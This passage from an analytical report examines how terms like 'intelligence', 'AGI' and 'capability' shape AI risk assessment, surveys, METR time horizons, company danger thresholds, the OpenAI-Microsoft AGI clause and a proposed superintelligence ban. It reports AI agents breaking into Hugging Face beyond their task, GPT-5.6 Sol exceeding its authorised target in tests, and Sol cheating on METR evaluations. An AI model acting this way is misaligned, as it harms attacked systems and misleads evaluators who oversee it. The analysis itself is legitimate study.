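Chalmers's method suggests that part of the dispute is verbal and part is empirical. If a realist and a pluralist agree on exactly how ants and people find their way, they seem to be disagreeing only about words when they argue over whether both solve "the same problem". But they can still disagree about whether a model's abilities improve together. Researchers could test this by giving a model extra training in software alone and checking whether it gets better at planning laboratory work. If it does, a regulator can treat progress in software as a warning about biology; otherwise, the regulator has to test each skill separately.

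The dispute over "emergent" abilities also has an empirical part. Realists have taken sudden jumps in test scores as a sign that larger models acquire new abilities. Critics reply that a pass-or-fail test can make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose a model has to get five digits right to pass, and its chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 90%. Its chance of passing then rises from $0.5^5$, about 3%, to $0.9^5$, about 59%. Researchers can check whether the underlying progress is smooth by scoring each digit separately. Even if it is, the jump can matter for risk assessment, because an attack may also succeed only if all five of its steps do.

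Oldenburg and colleagues concede that, for a pluralist, "intelligence" comes to mean any way of coping that works, so the word distinguishes almost nothing. They think other properties, such as danger to other agents, then become more useful, a view close to the case for setting the word aside.

People's conceptions of intelligence are also less closely tied to their models of risk than Oldenburg and colleagues suggest. A pluralist can fear a machine that has several separate dangerous skills, and one may be enough to break into a hospital's network. A realist may suspect, as Müller does, that a broadly intelligent machine would reconsider bad goals. Oldenburg and colleagues inferred people's conceptions from their published work rather than from a survey, and they acknowledge that many researchers worry about both kinds of risk. In the earlier survey of language researchers, views on whether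 models could "understand" were at most weakly related to fear of catastrophe, and the same may be true of views on "intelligence".

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

People who put today's harms first often complain that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

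Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. Every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

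One result fits the complaint. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. If the headlines had no effect, three or four of those tests would still be significant by chance before correction.

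The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss other harms. But survey participants can worry about two dangers at once, so the experiments don't show whether distraction happens when people have to choose between them, as a minister does with a limited budget or an editor does with a limited front page.

### What people make of experts who disagree

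People may worry less about a danger when experts seem divided over it. Most of the evidence comes from climate change, where researchers have tested the effect of telling people that experts agree. The theory behind these messages, described in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, is that people take agreement among scientists as a sign that the scientists are right. The theory predicts that people who learn the agreement is stronger than they thought will believe more in the problem, worry more about it and then support action.

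Telling people that scientists agree changes their estimates of that agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that these messages raised the estimates by more than half a standard deviation, but shifted people's own beliefs by only about a tenth of one. Most of the experiments on climate change came from the United States, so Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people from a wider range of countries. They told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening.

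The message raised people's estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, so a typical person who had read it would rank above about 68% of those who hadn't. The estimated effect on worry was 0.05 standard deviations, which would put a typical reader above only 52%, and the true effect could have been zero. The message had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that 88% of experts surveyed call climate change a crisis made no further difference. The participants were volunteers and mostly had degrees, so the figures may not hold for whole populations.

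Results on vaccines are mixed. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination* (2024) reports experiments in which a message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by around 10 percentage points, but found no evidence that this increased their support for vaccination. But *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* (2022) cites a large field study in the Czech Republic in which more people took a COVID-19 vaccine after learning how widely doctors trusted it. That study measured behaviour, so it deserves more weight than another survey. People may also care more about what their doctors trust than about what scientists in general think.

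Conflicting advice may do harm beyond the subject in dispute. In a 2014 study of American adults, Rebekah Nagler found that people who had seen more contradictory news about foods such as wine, fish and coffee were more confused about nutrition. Confused people were more likely to distrust nutrition advice in general, and those who distrusted it were less inclined to exercise or eat fruit and vegetables, even though experts had not disputed the value of either. A survey like this can't show that the news caused the distrust. If the news did cause it, a public quarrel over whether AI is "intelligent" might also make people less willing to listen to well-supported warnings about software flaws.

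Some people create an appearance of disagreement on purpose. A tobacco company's 1969 memo included the line "Doubt is our product." In the 2002 memo that recommended the term "climate change", Luntz also advised Republicans to keep stressing that the science was uncertain. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a 2017 experiment, measured the effect of such tactics. A consensus message alone raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points, and a misleading message that denied the consensus lowered them by 9. When people saw the consensus message and then the misleading one, their estimates barely changed overall. A general warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the original gain, and a detailed rebuttal in advance preserved about two-thirds.

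A dispute over words could have a similar effect by accident, if people mistake it for a dispute about danger. The consensus experiments suggest that it would change what people think experts believe much more than how much they worry themselves. But none of these experiments was about AI, and testing a single message can't show what years of hearing experts argue would do.

### Why AI has no equivalent of the 97%

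The climate message corrects people's estimates because it is true and many people don't know it. Between 97% and 99.9% of the relevant peer-reviewed research supports the claim that human activity is changing the climate, but people in Britain put the agreement at about 65%. The claim is also about something scientists have already measured, whereas estimates of an AI catastrophe are forecasts of something that has never happened.

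AI experts have no comparable consensus. Field notes that in the largest earlier survey of AI researchers, roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance, so most did not. A campaigner who said that experts agree on the danger of extinction would be wrong, since LeCun, for example, publicly disagrees. It would be just as misleading to say that experts disagree about everything, because 77% of Field's respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That figure comes from the one in ten people who replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

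Journalists can make the disagreement look simpler than it is by inviting one guest who puts the risk from AI at 0% and another who puts it at 99%. Viewers may conclude that experts form two equal camps, even if most would give a figure in between. Reporting how many experts fall into each range, for a specific outcome by a specific date, would be more informative.

Agreement is easier to find on narrower claims. OpenAI and METR both say that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a government can tell the public this without waiting for experts to agree about extinction risk.

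## Capability vocabularies compared

A government needs no theory of intelligence to report that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but planning for systems that don't exist yet requires more general terms. People who want to drop the word "intelligence" usually suggest "capabilities" instead, and several vocabularies now exist for describing capabilities. Labour terms describe how much human work machines could do, and impact terms describe how much AI changes the world. Task-length measures rate a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. Companies write danger thresholds into their safety rules, and public bodies such as the OECD publish scales for general readers.

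All of these are more specific than "intelligence", but disputes over words have continued. The clearest example comes from a survey that defined its terms with some care.

### Every task and every occupation

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 estimated when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave an even chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047 and full automation of labour by 2116.

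The gap of 69 years is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because the question about occupations told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". It also told them to ignore advantages that come from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. These instructions are easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. In one place it also defines high-level machine intelligence by a much easier standard from an older survey, doing most professions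 as well as a typical human. Respondents filling in a questionnaire can probably make similar mistakes, since specialists made these in a report with a chapter on definitions.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured the hardest job will probably give a later date than people who have pictured ordinary tasks. Some respondents may also have thought that a job includes deciding which tasks need doing. That would be a belief about what will be hard to automate, and the survey can't separate it from confusion about the words. Researchers could find out more by showing people both definitions and asking whether one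 event could happen without the other.

Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation already differed widely before the current AI boom, although the two definitions describe nearly the same event. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years and of full automation within 122 years. In 2022 the corresponding dates were 2060 and 2164. A year later they were 2047 and 2116, which is 13 and 48 years earlier. A minister who asked in 2023 how long it would be before machines could do all human work could have been told 24 years or 93, depending on which definition was used.

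Newer forecasts use different questions, so they don't show whether the gap has closed. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. They also report that the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus needs checkable criteria, and the ones it chose are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

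### Judging AI by its effects

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition applies regardless of what happens inside the machine, but it doesn't specify what forecasters should look for. Some forecasters have since used a tenfold acceleration in economic growth as the criterion, and others have used the automation of a large share of mental work.

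*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey, conducted at three AI conferences, that measured AI capability by the share of paid human tasks machines could do. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5% of these tasks and would be able to do 60% within ten years. The median forecasts gave an even chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so respondents expected the rise from 90% to 99% to take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%. This may help explain the puzzle in the larger survey. If some people read "every task" as "nearly every task", while "all occupations" made others think of the last few jobs to be automated, their dates could differ by decades.

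Impact terms are more useful to a finance ministry than to a hospital. Sarma and colleagues point out that the productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after firms began to adopt electricity. AI may spread faster, but a measure based on growth will still show a change only after it has happened. It also doesn't distinguish a cure for cancer from an arms race if both have large effects. The theft of a hospital's records would not appear in it.

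People often fail to distinguish between a system existing, firms using it widely, and society changing as a result. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Such differences can affect policy. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2024 war games, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

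### From success rates to hours

METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

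$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. The fitted curve has a $\beta$ of 0.6 and passes through 50% at two hours, which is the model's horizon.

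On the same curve, the success rate is 80% for tasks of about 24 minutes and 99% for tasks of about 36 seconds. A company that needs work done correctly almost every time would therefore learn little from the figure "two hours".

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker could therefore not complete much more than two-thirds of these tasks by retrying, even if one success per task were enough. If every attempt instead had an independent 50% chance, five attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

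In 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. That rate is consistent with the increase from o3 to Astra. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about 4.4 doublings, and Astra came out less than 17 months after o3, so each doubling took about 3.7 months. This is only a rough check, because METR changed its set of tasks in between.

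A time horizon of one working week on software tasks still falls well short of the ability to do a working week of a job. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can usually score. The people who provided the completion times had little background, like a contractor on the first day, so they were slower than an employee who knew the code. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar growth but very different horizons.

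The November update added harder cases. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six leading models real tasks from its office and found that none met the standard it expects of employees.

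In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared estimates of METR's horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from an index of test scores, so the ratios are rough, but only an enormous error would account for all of a 33-fold difference. It is more likely that "a task of eight hours" means something different in a tidy test than in a working laboratory.

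So many people may misread the chart because hours are easy to picture. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) called it a Rorschach test, because optimists take it as evidence that AGI is close, while people worried about safety take it as evidence of approaching disaster. The chart does not measure how close either one is. Sydney Von Arx of METR, quoted by Thompson, said that people are "reading too much into the graph". Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to think that a model with a two-hour horizon works alone for two hours.

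### Thresholds for danger

A model can help somebody build a weapon without counting as AGI, so AI companies set thresholds for particular dangers. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also included harmful manipulation, such as changing people's beliefs in high-stakes situations. These thresholds are much closer to a risk assessment than a time horizon is, because each describes a way people could get hurt.

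The companies set different thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A higher threshold applied if AI progressed as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. OpenAI's "high" level was a model as useful to each of its researchers as a very good mid-career engineer would have been in 2024. Its "critical" level included progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. A model could therefore pass a threshold at one company and fall well short at the other, even if both companies agreed on what it could do.

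In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside group METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

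"Twice as fast" and Anthropic's higher threshold from 2025 sound alike but use different baselines. If progress in 2024 and 2025 was already faster than the average since 2018, doubling it would more than meet Anthropic's threshold. METR's range also extends from well below a doubling to well above it.

The November results also cast doubt on the order of the thresholds. Anthropic placed automating a junior researcher below doubling the pace of progress, presumably because it expected the automation to come first. METR's findings suggest that progress can double while models still can't design a useful evaluation. They don't prove it, since many junior researchers may be unable to design a new evaluation either, and Anthropic may have better models than the public ones METR tested. But a company that waited for a model to replace an employee could miss a large acceleration from models that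 do parts of many people's work.

Outsiders can't easily check such judgements. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Public scales and a comparison

In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published indicators for policymakers that rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, social interaction, vision and object handling. Each scale runs from level 1 to level 5, which represents full human ability. Using evidence up to late 2024, the OECD's experts placed AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

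A minister can read nine ratings in a minute and see that machines are better at language than at handling objects. But the ratings go out of date quickly. The evidence behind them predates o3, and METR's time horizon has since grown more than twentyfold. An average rating can also leave out the one skill that matters. For example, a model at level 2 for problem solving might still be very good at finding flaws in software.

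| Vocabulary | Can people observe it? | Is it tied to a route to harm? | Can somebody game it? | Can a lay reader grasp it? | Does it cover propensity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour terms | Partly, by testing machines at particular jobs | Only to lost work | A company can announce success early | Yes, but feasibility is easy to confuse with adoption | No |
| Impact terms | Yes, but late | No | Hardly, since it depends on national statistics | Yes, in outline | No |
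| Time horizon | Yes, up to the length of the longest tasks | Partly, through tasks in cybersecurity and AI research | Yes, by training on similar tasks; models also cheat | The unit is easy, but its meaning often isn't | No, though cheating can distort the score |
| Danger thresholds | Mostly from inside the company | Yes | Yes, when the company writes the rule and judges the result | With some explanation | Mostly not |
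| OECD indicators | Yes, through experts' reading of test results | No | Less directly, through the tests behind them | Yes | No |

The last column is the weakest. Capability terms describe what a system can do, not its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it is free to do otherwise. Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed propensity at a later step. Once a model could automate a junior researcher's work, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals.

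Companies can report propensity separately from capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. That is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs. Zero failures in 100 runs, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Because the test is based on a well-known failure, Astra may also do worse in situations that nobody thought to include.

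### What it means for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, show that a test doesn't simply reveal whether a model can do something, though people often talk as if it does. They imagine testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He might have the ability but fail because the room is badly lit. He might also pass without having it, if he had memorised these particular vases or if the forgeries all happened to be in worse condition than the originals.

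A language model can answer a test question correctly without having the ability being tested. If somebody tells a model to answer 57 to any question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin also discuss BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as checking whether the two sentences shared many words. When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, its performance fell.

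Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Trying in this sense doesn't require a mind. A model is trying to add if addition is the best explanation of its answers. Harding and Sharadin suggest checking this by changing the numbers or the phrasing of the questions. If the model is trying to add, only changes to the numbers should change its answers.

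On this account, training a model to refuse dangerous requests usually makes it less likely to try but leaves its ability intact. A filter that blocks its answers also leaves the ability intact, although the model and filter together may be safe. A risk assessor should therefore say whether "cannot" describes the model itself or the product that customers use. This matters because someone who steals the model could run it without the filter.

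METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three results: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of them reliable.

Under Harding and Sharadin's method, testers would discard the runs in which the model wasn't trying to do the task, which seems to favour the figure of 71 hours. But models may cheat most on the tasks they can't do honestly. Suppose a model honestly solves three of ten long tasks, fails one and cheats on six. Without the six, its success rate is 75%. Its true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if it could have solved none of the six, to 90%, if it could have solved them all. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result becomes less reliable as testers discard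 more runs. METR would need to know how Sol does on the same tasks when it can't cheat.

"Capability", the replacement for "intelligence", can be ambiguous too, because engineers also use it in another sense. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) uses it for a detailed specification of how a model is expected to behave, such as handling negation correctly, and measures how often the model falls short. An engineer who says that a model lacks a capability may mean that it fails too often to be sold, but a security official may conclude that it can't do the task at all.

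### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

All these terms depend on tests, which raises the problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what people say it measures. Harding and Sharadin list several signs that it does. The test should look like a reasonable test of the ability, agree with other tests of the same ability, and differ from tests of other abilities. It should also resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. For example, testing someone on Yuan dynasty vases shows how well they would do with Ming vases only if the two are similar enough.

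METR's horizon looks like a reasonable test of software skill, but the comparisons with office work at Epoch AI and inside OpenAI suggest that it doesn't carry over well to messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly argued that METR's headline should have been that no model in its original data succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about Astra. The objection still applies, because a chart that shows the right trend for clean tasks can mislead people about the work they care about.

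Many tests lack even basic evidence of validity. In 2025 a team led by Andrew Bean reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare the models.

Even a valid test may not show how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI lacks a measure with equal units, like the degrees used for temperature. The time horizon is measured in hours, which are equal in length but measure human effort. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might take a small improvement in a model, and going from two to four hours a large one, or the reverse. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is therefore good evidence that models are improving, but much weaker evidence about whether "intelligence" or "capability" is growing exponentially.

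### When a test sets only a lower bound

A model may fail a test because the testers chose a poor prompt or harness, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions in which it does best. Even then, there may be better conditions that the testers didn't try. Saying that testers could not get a model to do a task is therefore a weaker claim than saying that the model can't do it, though the two can look the same in a summary.

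Very high scores are also uncertain because, as Understanding AI explains, METR can't tell where a model's ability ends unless the model fails some tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks in early 2026, so its horizon had no clear upper limit. Before the November update, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. A model that solved all five could still have a true success rate of only 55% on tasks that long, since a model with that rate would solve all five about one time in twenty. It could also be capable of tasks ten times as long.

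A company that wants to show its model is below a danger threshold needs an upper bound on the model's capability, so it needs a test that the model fails because it lacks the capability. If the model passes every part of the test, the company should treat the threshold as possibly crossed until it has a harder test. This rule can flag harmless models, since they can also pass an easy test, but without it a company could keep claiming its model is below the threshold by never writing a harder one.

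### The return of the old dispute in "autonomy"

Danger thresholds often depend on whether a model can act "autonomously". In cybersecurity, the word usually means that nobody has to guide the model step by step. Some definitions of AGI also require the system to form its own goals. Searle thought autonomy required consciousness, so he denied that computers have any. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were autonomous in the cybersecurity sense but not in Searle's. A company that preferred not to count the attack could point out that people had given the agents their original task.

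METR also warns that its time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can act autonomously. Capability terms can bring back the dispute over "understanding" too. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that a behavioural test can't separate "genuine" understanding of language from sensitivity to which words occur together, if the two would produce the same answers in every situation. If a threshold required real understanding, evaluators would therefore still face the Chinese room argument, and a company could use the unresolved dispute as an excuse to keep releasing models.

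A better threshold describes what the evaluators will count. It could replace "can autonomously attack well-protected systems" with a list of twenty named test networks, the defences on each, and the number the model must break into after a single starting instruction. Two evaluators with opposite views about machine minds could apply that rule and get the same result. A company could still get around it by sending one pointless message during each attack and declaring that the model had received help, so the rule should count a message as help only if it told the model something it needed to know.

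## Laws and contracts that turn on the definition

A company can rewrite its own safety rules when a word in them causes trouble, but it needs the other party's agreement to change a contract, and it can't change a statute. This is why Chalmers exempts courts and contracts from his advice to drop disputed words. If a contract ends payments when "AGI" arrives, for example, someone has to decide whether it has arrived.

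### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI clause

When Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in 2019, it gained rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights excluded AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would decide when a system met that definition. The charity that controlled OpenAI at the time had promised that AGI would benefit everyone, so the clause was meant to keep AGI out of an ordinary commercial deal.

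The clause let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights by applying a vague phrase, "most economically valuable work," which could mean most tasks, most jobs, or the work that earns most of the world's wages. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so neither was a neutral judge of what the models could do.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum it owed its earliest investors. Wired later reported that the contract called this "sufficient AGI" and required Microsoft's agreement that OpenAI had reached it.

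Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, although the profits a system "could" generate are still a forecast. But this test has little to do with what a machine can do to people. OpenAI might earn $100 billion by selling advertisements in a mediocre chatbot. A system able to replace most office workers might lose money if it cost too much to run, or if a rival gave a similar one away. A hospital's security staff who heard that OpenAI had reached AGI in this sense would learn something about the company's finances, but little about the risk to their hospital.

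The companies changed the arrangement again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but the term "AGI" remained vague because the companies announced no definition for the experts to apply. Experts using different published definitions would have reached different verdicts on the same models.

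The same agreement made the verdict less important by extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came sooner. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

In April 2026 the companies stopped tying the payments to AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technological progress. Brockman's remark in September, "I think we're there," therefore didn't threaten Microsoft's revenue. After spending seven years on the definition, the two companies settled on a date, which nobody can dispute. A date is a sensible basis for dividing money, but it wouldn't work for a safety law, because a dangerous system may arrive sooner.

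### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says the bill is meant to stop companies "building machines humans cannot control". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face.

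*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition is illegal. The first definition covers a system that can "match or exceed" humans over a wide range of mental tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

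The word "match" makes the first definition much broader than the bill's title suggests. A system that only matches humans across a broad range of tasks is closer to what many people call AGI than to what researchers call superintelligence. If Huang was right that AGI had arrived, a prosecutor could argue that the banned machines were already on sale. News reports made the definition sound narrower. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". The definition also doesn't specify which humans a system must match. A model may match an average adult at law, medicine and programming but still fall short of a good lawyer, doctor or programmer.

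The bill also bans systems with a "precursor characteristic", its term for anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six such characteristics, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including inside a company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

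Some of these describe a way of causing harm that any risk assessment should include. Others could cover harmless programs if a court read them literally. For example, a poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs, and a spam filter that adjusts itself after each message arguably modifies its own functions.

Del Schlangen objects in Reason that the bill would ban AI that companies already use. He points out that the sponsors described today's models in their press release as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". METR had found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Schlangen concedes that people could argue over whether a doubling is a "great" acceleration, but thinks they could not argue over the word "automate".

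A model that does parts of a researcher's job has not necessarily automated research, and the leading models still did badly in November when METR asked them to design evaluations. But Schlangen needs only one of the six characteristics, and agents that broke into Hugging Face and reached its private records plainly had the one about hacking.

Casar had told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported. That answers the charge that the bill would stop all AI, which is broader than Schlangen's. A program that only reads X-rays would probably stay legal, but Casar did not say that the leading general models would. The sponsors had cited those models' capabilities as a reason to pass the bill. The sponsors and Schlangen therefore seem to agree about much of what the bill covers, and to disagree about whether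 a government should ban a system for something it could do but has not yet done.

A second answer might come from the sponsors' summary, under which the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might then keep its model if it removed the forbidden capability. This would be hard, because the first characteristic on the list is a "capacity", and a model that could speed up AI research but always refused to would still have it.

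The penalties make the wording matter more. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, companies could face a "corporate death penalty", and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. An engineer would need to know in advance whether a model "could lead to" superintelligence. The sceptics and the concerned forecasters might give opposite answers to that question even after eight weeks of study.

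People's positions on the bill don't simply follow their views about the word, and some don't require a view on whether Astra is AGI. Marcus, who denied that AGI had arrived, was open to a temporary pause of several years but thought a permanent, unilateral ban went too far (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Cappelletti reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because he thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

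The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. The term appears only once in the existing bill, without a definition, so a narrower bill would need to define it. It could set a limit on the pace of progress, but METR's estimate for Anthropic would be too rough to show whether the company had exceeded a limit of, for example, twice the earlier pace.

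An earlier Senate bill, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defines a system as superintelligence only if it operates autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Sanders and Casar's definition requires only one item from a longer list. The consequences also differ, with Hawley and Blumenthal's bill having the government test advanced systems and assess the prospect of superintelligence. A company that deployed an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

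### The statement of October 2025

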